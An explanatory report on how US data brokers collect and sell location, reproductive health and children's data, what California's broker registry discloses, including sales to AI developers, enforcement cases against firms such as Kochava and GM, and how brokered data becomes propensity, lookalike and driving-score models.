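# Data brokers and the training of AI and marketing models on location, reproductive health and children's data

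## How data brokers obtain and sell personal data

A data broker is a company that collects personal data about people it has no direct dealings with and sells that data to others. Its customers include advertisers, insurers, lenders, political campaigns and government agencies. They also include developers of generative AI, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026). Some brokers sell little more than names and addresses, while others sell a record of where a phone has been over the past year, or inferences about a person that the broker has derived or guessed from other data.

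California regulates data brokers more closely than most states. Its Delete Act, a 2023 law on data broker registration and deletion, requires every broker to tell the state whether it collects precise geolocation, reproductive health data or data about minors, according to *Privacy Without Remedy*, a study of how well brokers comply (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026). Precise geolocation means data that locates a person or device within a small radius, commonly 1,750 or 1,850 feet. These categories overlap, since a phone's position can show that its owner was at a fertility clinic or a school.

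### Who counts as a data broker

Section 1798.99.80 of the California Civil Code defines a data broker as a business that "knowingly collects and sells to third ..." of someone with whom it has no "direct relationship". Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, rules in force since January 1, 2026, a direct relationship exists only if the person intended to deal with the business, for instance to buy its product or ask about it. Collecting data directly from someone's device does not by itself create one. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Think You're Not a Data Broker?*, attributes this wording to the agency's wish to cover companies whose cookies and pixels (tracking code on other firms' websites) gather data from visitors who don't know those companies exist.

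A company can also be a broker for only some of the data it holds. A shop that buys outside data about its own customers and resells it is a broker of that data, even though the customers know the shop. The agency also reads "sale" broadly, writing in a decision quoted by Morrison Foerster that "a sale is a sale." In that decision, it ordered ROR Partners, a marketing firm, to pay $56,600 for failing to register, because the firm had built lists of people such as frequent health-club visitors and supplied them to clients as part of a larger advertising service.

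Other states define data brokers differently. Texas's definition depends on whether the business collected the data directly from the person, and it does not require that the business act knowingly. New Jersey's 2026 law requires some companies to register if they sell people's data to brokers, even though they have a direct relationship with those people. *Understanding Data Brokers* (2026), a paper from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, compares these definitions, which differ enough that the same company may be a broker in one state but not in another.

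Several other kinds of business handle the same data and can be mistaken for brokers. One is the first-party collector, a company that a person knowingly uses, such as an app developer, a retailer or a carmaker. It may sell data, and brokers depend on such sales, but in California a company does not become a broker by selling data that its own customers gave it.

An advertising exchange is a marketplace where apps and websites auction their ad space. According to the technology blog of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, the exchange passes personal data to bidders so that they can decide what the space is worth. The exchange's purpose is to sell ad space, but California interprets "sale" so broadly that an exchange may sometimes still count as a data broker.

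Most people-search sites are data brokers. They differ from marketing brokers in that their customers pay a small fee to look up one named person, rather than taking millions of records at a time.

Credit bureaus compile reports on how people borrow and repay, which lenders use to decide on loans. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act governs that work, and California exempts a company from its data broker law "to the extent" that the federal act covers it. A company can therefore be exempt for some of its activities and not for others. Experian, best known as a credit bureau, also runs a database called ConsumerView, which the Centre for Information Policy Leadership lists as an example of data brokerage. The California Privacy Protection Agency requires brokers that claim to be covered by the federal act to estimate what share of their data collection and sales it covers.

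### From a phone to a buyer

Much of what the public knows about the trade in location data comes from complaints that the FTC filed against three brokers: Kochava, in the *Second Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024); Mobilewalla, in *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*; and Gravy Analytics, in *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc*. The complaints contain allegations that no court has tested at trial. But the FTC drew heavily on the companies' own marketing pages, data tables and emails, so its account of how the products work is better supported than its claims about injury.

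App developers commonly add software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made packages from other companies that handle advertising, analytics or maps. Android does not separate an app's permissions from those of the SDKs inside it, so when a user lets a weather app access her location, the SDKs in that app can access it too.

A software kit inside an app can locate a phone without GPS. Wi-Fi routers and Bluetooth beacons stay in one place, so a list of the ones nearby is enough to work out where the phone is. In *Your Signal, Their Data*, Girish, Reardon and colleagues (2025) examined 52 Android kits that can scan for these signals and found them in 9,976 apps. They ran apps on a specially prepared phone, fed it artificial signals and watched what the apps did. Of the apps with these kits, 86% collected at least one sensitive item, such as an email address, GPS coordinates or the scan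 results themselves. This figure does not describe Android apps in general, because the researchers chose only kits that could scan.

Some data brokers give app developers free software or money in return for data. According to the FTC, Kochava gave developers a free analytics kit on condition that they grant it a perpetual and irrevocable licence to the data. The kit reported how people used an app, while Kochava bought its location data from other brokers. In a lawsuit that The Record covered in *Texas sues Allstate, alleging it violated data privacy rights*, the Texas attorney general alleged that Arity, a subsidiary of the insurer Allstate, spent millions of dollars to place tracking code in apps and gathered location and movement data on more than 45 million Americans.

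Brokers can also get location data through an ad auction, without a contract with the app. When the weather app has an empty ad space, code in the app sends an exchange a "bid request" that describes the phone and, if location sharing is on, gives its coordinates. The exchange forwards the request to possibly dozens of bidders. The winner's ad appears within a fraction of a second, but the losing bidders receive the data too.

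The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla kept consumer data from ad auctions even when it lost the auction and even though the exchanges' terms forbade this. The company estimated that about 60% of its consumer data between January 2018 and June 2020 came from auctions. In 2019, it collected more than 273 million phone identifiers with locations attached. The number of people may be lower, since one person may own two phones or change identifiers. The FTC's final order bars Mobilewalla from collecting auction data for any purpose except taking part in the auctions.

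The advertising ID is a string of letters and digits that Apple's or Google's operating system assigns to each phone. It lets companies link records from different apps to one device. Without it, a broker could not easily tell that coordinates from a weather app and coordinates from a game came from the same phone. Resetting the ID should break the link, but often doesn't. Girish and colleagues found that 19% of the kits they studied tied the advertising ID to an identifier that does not change, which Google prohibits for advertising unless the company is sufficiently open about it. Kochava associated several advertising IDs with a single consumer, which the FTC alleged could allow it to follow someone even after a reset.

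The record then passes from the app or auction to an aggregator, a broker that merges feeds from many suppliers. Gravy Analytics claimed to process over 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. Some of its suppliers had bought their data from other suppliers, and buyers lose track of what device owners agreed to through such resales. One supplier showed Gravy the screen on which people had agreed to share their location. The FTC alleged that the screen opened with "Let's get you some cash", promised nearby offers and did not mention data brokers. Mobilewalla's checks were also limited. Some of its suppliers drew on thousands of apps, but it typically looked at the notices in three to five of them, once, before signing the contract.

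Records tied to an advertising ID can be linked to a person with little work, although brokers often describe them as anonymous. Most people sleep at home, so a device's location at night usually shows where its owner lives. Kochava told prospective customers that it identified a device's home from its resting position between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., excluding known business addresses. Using a free sample of Kochava's data, FTC staff traced one phone from a women's reproductive health clinic to a single-family house.

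Kochava sold buyers a separate file that linked advertising IDs to names, home addresses, emails and phone numbers, and said it covered more than 300 million people in the US. Other brokers match records using hashed emails or phone numbers. Hashing turns an email address or phone number into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. The same input always gives the same string under the same method, so two companies can compare their hashed lists to find the people they have in common.

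The simplest product for a broker to sell is a raw feed of location data. Each row of Kochava's feed recorded one sighting of a phone, with its advertising ID, the time, latitude and longitude, an estimate of the error in metres, and the IP address. Until about June 2022, anyone with a free Amazon Web Services account could find a $25,000 subscription to the feed, along with a free sample, on Amazon's data marketplace. One day of the sample contained over 327 million rows from about 61.8 million devices, or about five rows per device. Kochava advertised more than 90 daily sightings per device for the paid feed, and the gap is a reason to treat brokers' sales figures with caution. Gravy delivered its feeds as daily or weekly files, or through a connection that let the buyer's software query the data directly.

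A segment is a list of people or devices sold under a label. A broker builds one by choosing a place, an event or a type of app and listing every advertising ID that appeared there. Gravy offered more than 1,100 segments, from "Early Risers" to "Parents with Young Kids". It also sold a "persona" product that took one advertising ID and returned every label attached to it.

A score, which is a number that a model gives to each person, is further removed from the original record. In marketing it is usually a propensity score, which estimates how likely someone is to have a trait or take an action. Insurers also buy scores. Gueorguieva and colleagues recount that General Motors sold its customers' driving data to two brokers, who used it to build risk scores for car insurers.

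Buyers may in turn sell data to others. One Kochava customer bought location data and sold its own segments, including "Likely Republican Voter", which it said drew on visits to "Republican focused political events" and conservative venues. The FTC did not name this customer, but in its complaint against Gravy Analytics it attributed a segment with the same name and description to Gravy, which suggests that one of these brokers was supplying the other.

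### Other sources of brokered data

Public records are an older source of data than phones. Brokers collect property deeds, voter files, professional licences and, under legal restrictions, motor vehicle records. They also get data from forms that people fill in. For example, Acxiom, a large marketing broker, gathered data through warranty cards, product registrations and contest entries, according to the Centre for Information Policy Leadership. Retailers and loyalty schemes supply purchase histories.

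Connected cars are a newer source of personal data. The FTC alleged that General Motors used a misleading sign-up process for its OnStar service, collected data on drivers' precise location and driving behaviour, and sold it without their consent.

Brokers also buy from one another, which is how Kochava got its location data and the contents of its profile file. Morrison Foerster reports that Datamasters, a reseller that California fined $45,000 for failing to register, had bought and resold the names and contact details of millions of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and other conditions. After a few such sales, it is very hard for people to find out where a record about them came from or what they originally agreed to.

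### US privacy law in outline

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. Congress has instead passed separate laws for credit reports, financial institutions and medical records. The medical law, HIPAA, does not cover the location signal of a phone in a hospital, according to Scaturro and Zenda's *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (2026). A 2024 act forbids brokers to pass sensitive data to foreign adversaries. The remaining federal protection is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce and which the FTC enforces slowly, one company at a time. The agency sued Kochava in 2022, and the two sides did not file a proposed settlement until May 2026. The settlement, to which Kochava's competitors are not party, would stop Kochava from selling data tied to sensitive locations without people's affirmative consent,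 according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026). The law firm Proskauer, in *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026), judged the terms largely in line with the FTC's earlier location settlements, with perhaps somewhat narrower relief.

States have filled part of the gap. California passed the first consumer privacy law in 2018, and Gueorguieva and colleagues count twenty-two more states since 2019. These laws restrict the sale of personal data in different ways. An opt-out rule lets a company sell data until the person tells it to stop, an opt-in rule forbids the sale without consent, and a ban forbids it even with consent. State laws often exempt activity covered by federal credit-reporting and financial privacy laws, and California's broker law also exempts activity covered by state insurance privacy law and medical privacy law.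 Which law applies can therefore depend on what the buyer does with the data. The FTC's order against General Motors restricts sharing with "consumer reporting agencies", the Fair Credit Reporting Act's term for companies such as credit bureaus. So driving data that state privacy law governs while the carmaker holds it may come under federal credit-reporting law once a broker turns it into an insurance score.

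## What brokers disclose about the three kinds of data

Brokers first made the Delete Act's declarations about precise geolocation, reproductive health data and minors' data in 2024. California had already created its data broker registry with a 2019 law modelled on Vermont's, according to *SB 1104* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee.

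California requires a company that acted as a data broker in the previous year to register each January and pay $6,000. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules, someone who knows the business must certify its answers under penalty of perjury. Brokers answer only yes or no about location, reproductive health and children's data, so the answers don't show how many people a broker holds data on or where the data came from.

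The same rules define a minor as a person whom the broker knows to be under 16, and they treat a broker that wilfully disregards someone's age as knowing it. When asked about minors' data, a broker can therefore answer no if it holds data only on 16- and 17-year-olds, or on younger children whose ages it has had no reason to know.

The definition of reproductive health care data is much wider. It covers buying condoms or prenatal vitamins, using a period-tracking app, getting treatment for erectile dysfunction, and telling a dating app that one wants children. It also covers inferences about any of these, so a broker that guesses from a woman's shopping that she is pregnant should answer yes. Precise geolocation that relates to reproductive treatment counts too.

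### Counts by category

The first disclosures became public in March 2024. Of 480 registered brokers, 24 declared minors' data, 79 precise geolocation and 25 reproductive health data, according to The Record's *Dozens of data brokers disclose selling reproductive healthcare info, precise geolocation*. Acxiom, Experian, Comscore and LexisNexis Risk Solutions each declared at least one of the three.

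The declaration covers only the collection of the data, although the headline describes these brokers as selling it. Under the current law, set out in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 361* (2025), brokers still make separate declarations about which types of data they collect and whether they "shared or sold" any data to certain kinds of buyer. A broker might, for example, collect location data to check for fraud and never sell it.

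SB 1104, the bill that the Senate committee analysed, would have narrowed this gap by making brokers disclose whether they sell inferences drawn from minors' data or reproductive health data. A Senate committee held the bill in May 2026, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (*SB 1104*, 2026).

Gueorguieva and colleagues tallied the 2025 registry, which had 522 brokers. About 4% (roughly 20 firms) declared that they collect minors' data, 16% (roughly 85) precise geolocation and 2% (roughly 10) reproductive health data. The number declaring reproductive health data had fallen from 25 a year earlier. Some firms may have stopped collecting it, left the registry or read the question differently, but the yes-or-no answers don't show which.

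In March, California published its 2026 registry, which covers activity in 2025. It named more than 500 brokers, including General Motors and T-Mobile, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026). About 110 of them said they collect precise geolocation data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026). By May the registry had grown to about 570 firms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026).

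The number of geolocation brokers rose from about 85 to about 110, but this does not prove that more companies were tracking phones. California was pursuing unregistered brokers during this period, and its broad definition of a broker took effect in January 2026. Both may have led companies that had collected location data for years to register.

### Declaring the buyers

Since 2026, California has required brokers to declare whether, in the past year, they shared or sold data to a developer of generative AI, a "foreign actor", the federal government, a state government or law enforcement (except under a subpoena or court order). Before then, they did not have to tell the state anything about their buyers. Senate Bill 361, which the governor signed in October 2025, introduced the requirement. It also added citizenship and immigration status, union membership, sexual orientation, gender identity,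 biometric data and account logins to the list of data types.

The act defines a generative AI developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" such a system. This definition depends on who the buyer is, regardless of how the buyer uses the data. A broker must answer yes if a company that builds chatbots buys a list of sales leads from it, even if the company never uses the list to train a model. But a broker can answer no if it sells only to a reseller that then supplies an AI developer.

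*Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), an enforcement advisory from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), gives a hypothetical example of a broker that collects people's locations through a software kit in other companies' apps. A chatbot startup buys information from the broker for a tool aimed at retailers. The advisory tells the broker to consider whether the startup counts as a generative AI developer, but does not answer the question. The regulator evidently thinks such a sale is plausible, but the example is not evidence that one has happened.

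### Sales to AI developers

In the 2026 registry, 32 brokers reported selling data to generative AI developers or sharing it with them, according to Stanford HAI. That is about 6% of the firms registered by May.

Nine of these brokers appear in *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026), an analysis by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC looked for brokers that had reported sales to foreign actors, and it also listed their other buyers and the sensitive data they declared.

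| Broker | Main business | Sensitive data in EPIC's list |
|---|---|---|
| Brandwatch | Social media monitoring | None |
| Clay Labs | Data for sales teams | Account logins |
| MaxMind | Estimating the location of internet addresses | None |
| Meltwater | Media monitoring | Gender identity |
| Moody's | Credit ratings and company data | None |
| PitchBook | Data on private companies and investors | Gender identity |
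| Similarweb | Measuring web traffic | Government ID numbers, citizenship, gender identity |
| Socialgist | Social media and forum posts | None |
| Warmly | Identifying website visitors for sales teams | None |

None of the nine brokers declared precise geolocation or reproductive health data. EPIC's list has no label for minors' data, so it doesn't show whether any of them declared that. These firms mostly deal in business contacts, company data and public posts rather than phone location data. They are on the list only because they also reported foreign sales, so the other 23 brokers that sell to AI developers may be quite different.

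When a broker declares the types of data it collects and the types of buyers it sells to, the registry does not show which buyers received which data. PitchBook declared that it collects gender identity data and that it sells to AI developers, but it may have sold them only company records. The registry therefore does not show whether any AI developer bought location, reproductive health or children's data from a broker. It also omits the size and date of each sale. Stanford HAI adds that little is known about how developers use the data they buy.

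### Sales to foreign actors, and seven corrections

EPIC found 33 brokers that had reported selling data to, or sharing it with, foreign actors in 2025. The Delete Act defines foreign actors as the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia and any company organised or based in those countries, so a sale to a Chinese retailer counts in the same way as a sale to the Chinese state. The Act requires brokers to disclose such sales but does not forbid them, although EPIC argues that some may break federal law.

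Five of the 33 also declared precise geolocation: the property data company CoStar, Healthcare.com, Irys, Media.net and Semcasting. Epsilon, a large marketing broker, declared reproductive health data. As with the AI developers, the registry does not show whether these firms sent their geolocation or reproductive health data abroad.

EPIC published the list on March 25, 2026. Within two days, seven of the brokers had told EPIC that they did not sell or share data with foreign actors and that their registrations were wrong. The seven included Irys, Media.net, and two brokers from the table above, Clay Labs and Warmly. Media.net added that it did not collect precise geolocation. If all seven were right, 26 brokers would remain, three of which declared that they collect precise geolocation. But EPIC relayed the companies' statements without checking them.

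An error rate of at least seven in 33 on such a serious question is a reason to doubt the other answers too. EPIC notes that some brokers may also have wrongly answered no. Those mistakes are less likely to come to light, because only a company wrongly listed as selling to Russia and China has a strong reason to complain.

Brokers must also report how many privacy requests they received, but Gueorguieva and colleagues found that the agency had automatically replaced blank answers with zeros in the 2025 registry file. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a broker listed with zero requests received none or skipped the question.

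In a September 2026 advisory, CalPrivacy confirmed that its investigators had seen incorrect registrations and had brought several cases over them. The fine is $200 for each day that wrong information stays in the registry, whether the broker lied or made a mistake. But after January 31, the agency's rules let a broker update only its contact details, not its answers about data and buyers, even if it finds a mistake in them.

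### Brokers missing from the registry

In April 2025, two advocacy groups, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, collected the broker registries of California, Texas, Oregon and Vermont and matched the entries by company name, email and web domain. They found 750 distinct brokers. Of these, 291 were missing from California's current registry, 309 from Vermont's, 475 from Oregon's and 524 from Texas's, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*

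Many of these companies may have had a good reason not to register. The 750 include firms that registered years ago and may since have left the business. A broker that handles only Texans' data has no duty to register in California. The states' laws also differ, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation explained to California's regulators in their *Analysis Report of Data Broker Registration Gaps* (2025). Vermont registers companies covered by federal credit-reporting law and has no minimum size, while California exempts those companies and leaves out many small firms. The comparison also misses every broker that has never registered anywhere.

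The 291 names are better read as leads for investigators. They include Kochava and Gravy Analytics, the location brokers that the FTC pursued, although their presence does not prove that either had to register in California that year. They also include the marketing firm Cybba and David Rickenbacher, the owner of Datamasters. California later penalised both companies for registration failures.

CalPrivacy's *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026) reports more than a dozen actions against unregistered brokers. One of the largest penalties, $116,490, went to LocateSmarter in August 2026, partly for failing to register, according to the law firm Rutan's *California Data Broker Developments*. Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers* (2026) reports that Michael Macko, the agency's head of enforcement,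 told a board meeting in May that he was not convinced the registry was complete.

Other states will add to these disclosures slowly. New Jersey's data broker law took effect in June 2026, but regulators have delayed registration until spring, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

### What Datamasters sold

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025) against the reseller Datamasters shows in unusual detail what an unregistered broker had for sale, because it reproduces parts of the company's website. One page gave the number of postal addresses, phone numbers and emails available for each ailment, including 435,245 postal addresses under Alzheimer's, 209,605 under bedwetting and 132,485 under childhood asthma. The order does not make clear whether the childhood asthma records named the children or their parents.

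Datamasters also posted a spreadsheet advertising 204,218 records of California students. The order does not give the students' ages, so some or all may have been adults. The order describes no phone location data, and none of the ailments it shows is a reproductive condition.

Datamasters' prices started at $40 per thousand names with an order of 5,000, or $200 in all. For $9,500, a customer could buy a database of 219 million consumer records, with 350 fields and no limit on its use. The broker also advertised 3,370 "Consumer Predictor Models", which it said could predict people's future purchases. The models covered subjects including health purchases, political affiliation and banking.

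Datamasters changed its account of its business several times. It first told the agency that it did no business in California. When investigators produced the student spreadsheet, it admitted that its suppliers had sent it Californians' data, but said it refused orders for California lists. According to the agency, the owner then acknowledged that the company had filled nationwide orders without removing Californians. A few days later, after hiring lawyers, the company withdrew that statement and said it screened every list. In the settlement, it admitted the findings about its products and its failure to register on time. It neither admitted nor denied the owner's statement or the finding that it had knowingly sold Californians' data.

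An honest registration would have revealed little of this. California's form has an entry for reproductive health data but none for health data in general, so the Alzheimer's list would not have appeared on it. The childhood asthma list would have counted as minors' data only if Datamasters knew it held data on children under 16, and even then the public would have seen only a "yes" for that entry.

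The $45,000 fine was based on how long Datamasters failed to register, not on what it sold. The settlement covers February 1 to September 13, 2025, which is 225 days at the legal rate of $200 a day. The same day, California announced a larger fine of $62,600 for the financial data company S&P Global, which had failed to register because of an administrative error, according to the law firm Baird Holm's *California Brings New Enforcement Actions Against Data Brokers* (2026).

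## How brokered data becomes a marketing or AI model

People use the word "training" for at least five activities, and only some of them involve a model that learns from the data. A retailer said to "train AI" on brokered data may only have bought a list of likely new parents and uploaded it to an advertising platform, and an insurer may only have looked up one number. In the table, a "label" is the known answer that a model learns to predict, such as a record that a customer bought a pram.

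| Use | Input | Label | Output | What the buyer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking a person up | An email, address or advertising ID | None | The matching record | Extra facts about the person, or a link to their phone |
| Rule-based segment | Visits, purchases, app use | None (a person writes the rule) | Yes or no for each person | A named list of people or devices |
| Propensity score | Many facts about each person | Whether each person in a training set has the trait | A number from 0 to 1 | Scores, or a list of the top scorers |
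| Lookalike model | A seed audience and a larger population | Whether each person is in the seed audience | A ranking | The people ranked highest |
| General model of movement or language | Sequences of visits or words | The next or missing item in each sequence | Predicted or invented sequences | The model, access to it, or synthetic data |

Lookups and rule-based segments involve no learning. For the other three, software adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers inside it) until the model's output fits the labels. One product can combine several uses. For example, a broker might match a shop's customers to their phones, use those customers as a seed audience, and sell the shop a list of people who resemble them.

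### Lookups and rule-based segments

In a lookup, the buyer submits something it already knows about a person and the broker returns a matching record. The industry calls this "identity resolution" when the aim is to link a person to phones and online accounts. Scores and segments often depend on these links. If a broker ties a clinic visit to the wrong person, even a perfect model will score that person incorrectly.

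Brokers that sell this service advertise their match rate, the share of submitted records that they can link to something. In *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality*, Konitzer and Rothschild (2026) tested whether the links were correct, using data from 2019 and 2020 that a survey company, PredictWise, had obtained from LiveRamp and Kochava. Both researchers had worked with PredictWise. LiveRamp had linked voter records to advertising IDs, and Kochava had linked advertising IDs to voter records. PredictWise had also surveyed people on their phones, so the researchers could compare the age and gender they reported with those in the linked voter record.

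LiveRamp found a device for 65% of the voter records it received. Age bracket and gender both agreed in 21.8% of the 119 links the researchers could check. Kochava matched 17% of the devices it received, and tied each matched device to almost eight voter records on average. Even among the matches it labelled as individual rather than household, age bracket and gender both agreed in only 23.6%.

Some wrong links will agree by luck, so the share of correct links is lower still. Let *a* be the observed rate of agreement, *b* the rate at which wrong links agree, and *π* the share of links that are correct. If correct links always agree, then

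*a* = *π* + (1 − *π*)*b*, which gives *π* = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

With five age brackets and two genders, *b* is about 10%. *π* is then (0.236 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 15%, for Kochava's individual matches and about 13% for LiveRamp. Konitzer and Rothschild also allowed for errors in the surveys and voter files. If 10% of correct links disagreed because of such errors, the estimates would rise only to 17% and 15%. The estimates depend more on *b*, which could be higher or lower than 10% when the wrong person belongs to the same household.

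The LiveRamp sample was small and not random, and both companies' products may have changed since 2020. The results still show that a match rate can be high even when many of the links are wrong.

A rule-based segment can be built without known examples. A rule such as "seen at a playground at least twice this month" will pick out parents, but also nannies and gardeners who work there. *Data and Incentives* (2020) lists the names of real segments from federal reports published in 2013 and 2014, including "Working-class Mom", "Thrifty Elders" and "Small Town Shallow Pockets". Brokers also sorted people by narrower facts, such as how many whiskey drinks they had drunk in the past 30 days and whether they had allergies.

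### Propensity scores

To build a propensity score, a company replaces the handwritten rule with one that a model learns from examples. For a pregnancy score, it needs a training set of people whose status it knows, perhaps from a baby-gift registry, and a set of facts about each of them, such as age, purchases and places visited. Logistic regression, a simple and common method, turns those facts (*x*₁ to *x*ₖ) into a probability *p* in two steps:

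*z* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*ₖ*x*ₖ

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The first step adds up the facts, each multiplied by a weight *β*. The second squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training means finding the weights that make the known answers most likely. If *y* is 1 for a person who is pregnant and 0 for one who is not, the software chooses the weights that maximise the sum, over everyone in the training set, of

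*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*).

This sum falls steeply when the model assigns a high probability to the wrong label. More elaborate models, such as decision trees and neural networks, replace the weighted sum of the inputs with a more flexible function but can learn from the same inputs and labels.

In an invented example, 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 are pregnant, or 1%, and one woman's other data also put her chance of being pregnant at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. She then buys prenatal vitamins, a purchase to which the model gives a weight of 3. This multiplies her odds by e³, or about 20, and raises her probability to about 17%. She is still probably not pregnant, even though the purchase is a strong clue, because so few people are pregnant to begin with.

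The company then picks a cut-off and flags everyone who scores above it. Suppose that the model finds 60% of the pregnant people and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- Pregnant people flagged: 60% of 1,000 = 600
- Other people flagged: 2% of 99,000 = 1,980
- Total flagged: 2,580
- Share of those flagged who are pregnant: 600 / 2,580 = 23%

A random list would contain 1% pregnant people, so this list is 23 times better than chance. However, 77% of the people on it are not pregnant, and it misses 400 people who are. A stricter cut-off would usually make the list more accurate but miss more pregnant people.

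This may be a good list for an advertiser, since sending a nappy coupon to someone who doesn't need it costs little. But most of the labels are wrong, so the list would be a poor basis for a decision about any one person. A broker can truthfully advertise the 23-fold improvement without mentioning those errors. Whether such a guess counts as sensitive data is a separate legal question.

### Lookalike models

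A lookalike model does not need to know who has a trait. The buyer supplies a seed audience, such as its existing customers, and the model ranks other people by how closely they resemble it. The system describes each person as a list of numbers, or vector, *x*. A simple method averages the vectors of the seed audience to get a typical member, *c*, and then scores everyone else by cosine similarity:

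*s*(*x*) = (*x* · *c*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The score is 1 when a person's vector points in the same direction as the typical member's, and falls as the directions diverge. Another method is to train a logistic regression to distinguish seed members, labelled 1, from a random sample of other people, labelled 0. Some people in the random sample will also have the trait, so the model's output is useful only for ranking people, not as the probability that a person has the trait.

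The buyer then decides how far down the ranking to go. Going from the top 1% of 10 million people to the top 5% increases the audience from 100,000 to 500,000, but the people added resemble the seed audience less.

The model picks up whatever the seed members have in common. If a buyer uploaded a list of phones seen at a fertility clinic, the model could rank people by age, neighbourhood and shopping habits to find others who might be having fertility treatment, even if the word "fertility" appeared nowhere in the system.

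Advertisers can see how many people clicked on an ad, but usually not whether those were the people they meant to reach. Konitzer and Rothschild explain that most identity-resolution companies strip out personal details before sending an audience to an advertising platform, and the platform does not tell the advertiser which individuals it reached.

### General Motors and the driving score

General Motors (GM) is the best-documented case of personal data passing through brokers and becoming a commercial score. Most of the details are allegations from two states' lawsuits. GM settled with California without admitting liability, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office.

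The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition*, filed in August 2024, describes how sensors in GM's cars recorded each trip, including speed, hard braking, seat belt use and GPS coordinates. GM signed a contract with the data analytics firm Verisk in October 2015 and a similar one with LexisNexis Risk Solutions in August 2019. Each broker paid GM several million dollars at the start and later shared the revenue it earned from insurers. GM also supplied customers' names, home addresses and vehicle identification numbers, so the brokers didn't have to guess who owned a car, as they often must with a phone.

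The contracts required each broker to build a database and use the trip data to calculate a "Driving Score" for each customer. GM developed the factors behind Verisk's score. Across the agreements, the behaviour that counted against drivers included hard braking, rapid acceleration, sharp turns, late-night driving and speeds over 80 miles per hour. The brokers then sold insurers licences to search the databases. When someone asked for a quote, an insurer with a LexisNexis licence could check whether that person had a record. Nine insurers bought licences from Verisk and looked up the scores of hundreds of thousands of GM customers. Texas alleges that insurers used scores and driving data to raise premiums, drop customers or refuse to cover them.

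The petition does not specify each factor's weight or whether the brokers derived the weights from accident claims. The score may have come from a trained model or from a formula that someone wrote by hand. A driver with a higher premium would see no difference, but a law that covered only the training of models might apply to the trained model and not to the formula.

GM had a similar agreement with Wejo, a British start-up that could also sell to buyers other than insurers. Wejo agreed to pay GM 70% of its licensing revenue. From December 2022, GM also sent Wejo records of what customers listened to on the radio.

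According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), GM gave LexisNexis the coordinates where drivers switched off their engines. These parking places could include homes, clinics and houses of worship. LexisNexis did not use the coordinates in its driver ratings in any state, so someone who examined only the finished score could not have known that the company held them. Verisk's contract forbade GM to send precise geolocation.

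According to the complaint, GM earned about $20 million nationwide from the two brokers. The complaint says the sales began in 2020, five years after the first contract in the Texas petition. GM sold Californians' data too, but insurers ordered no reports on California drivers, probably because state law forbids them to use driving data to set rates.

GM stopped the sales after The New York Times reported on them in March 2024. In May 2026 it agreed to pay $12.75 million in civil penalties, which the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) describes as then the largest penalty under the state's privacy act. The settlement, which needed court approval, bars GM from selling driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. Within 180 days, GM must delete the driving data it has kept, with exceptions for some internal uses and for customers who consent.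 It must also ask LexisNexis and Verisk to delete the driving data they hold. The terms the state announced do not mention the scores the brokers had already calculated.

The FTC has banned GM from sharing data with consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must get drivers' consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. The Nebraska Attorney General has also sued GM, describing the driving scores in much the same way.

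### How accurate brokers' profiles are

In the GM case, the brokers knew whose car they were scoring. Marketing profiles often rest on weaker evidence, such as browsing records. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019), an early study of these profiles, tested more than 90 audiences from 19 data brokers in three field tests.

The quality of the audiences varied greatly. In one test, an automated system delivered only 59% of a campaign to the target group. *Frontier Papers*, an online summary of marketing research, reports that in another test the brokers' profiles identified the intended people 24.4% of the time on average, while such people made up 26.5% of the population. Choosing people at random would therefore have worked slightly better. Becker's Hospital Review's *Data-driven targeted ad campaigns may not be more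 successful than randomized outreach* quotes Neumann as saying that the profiles identified gender at a rate "about the same as random chance".

The study tested segments based on demographics and interests, so its figures don't show how well brokers identify pregnant people or children. With segments based on phone location, a broker may also be right that a phone was at a clinic but wrong about why, since the owner might work there or have driven a friend.

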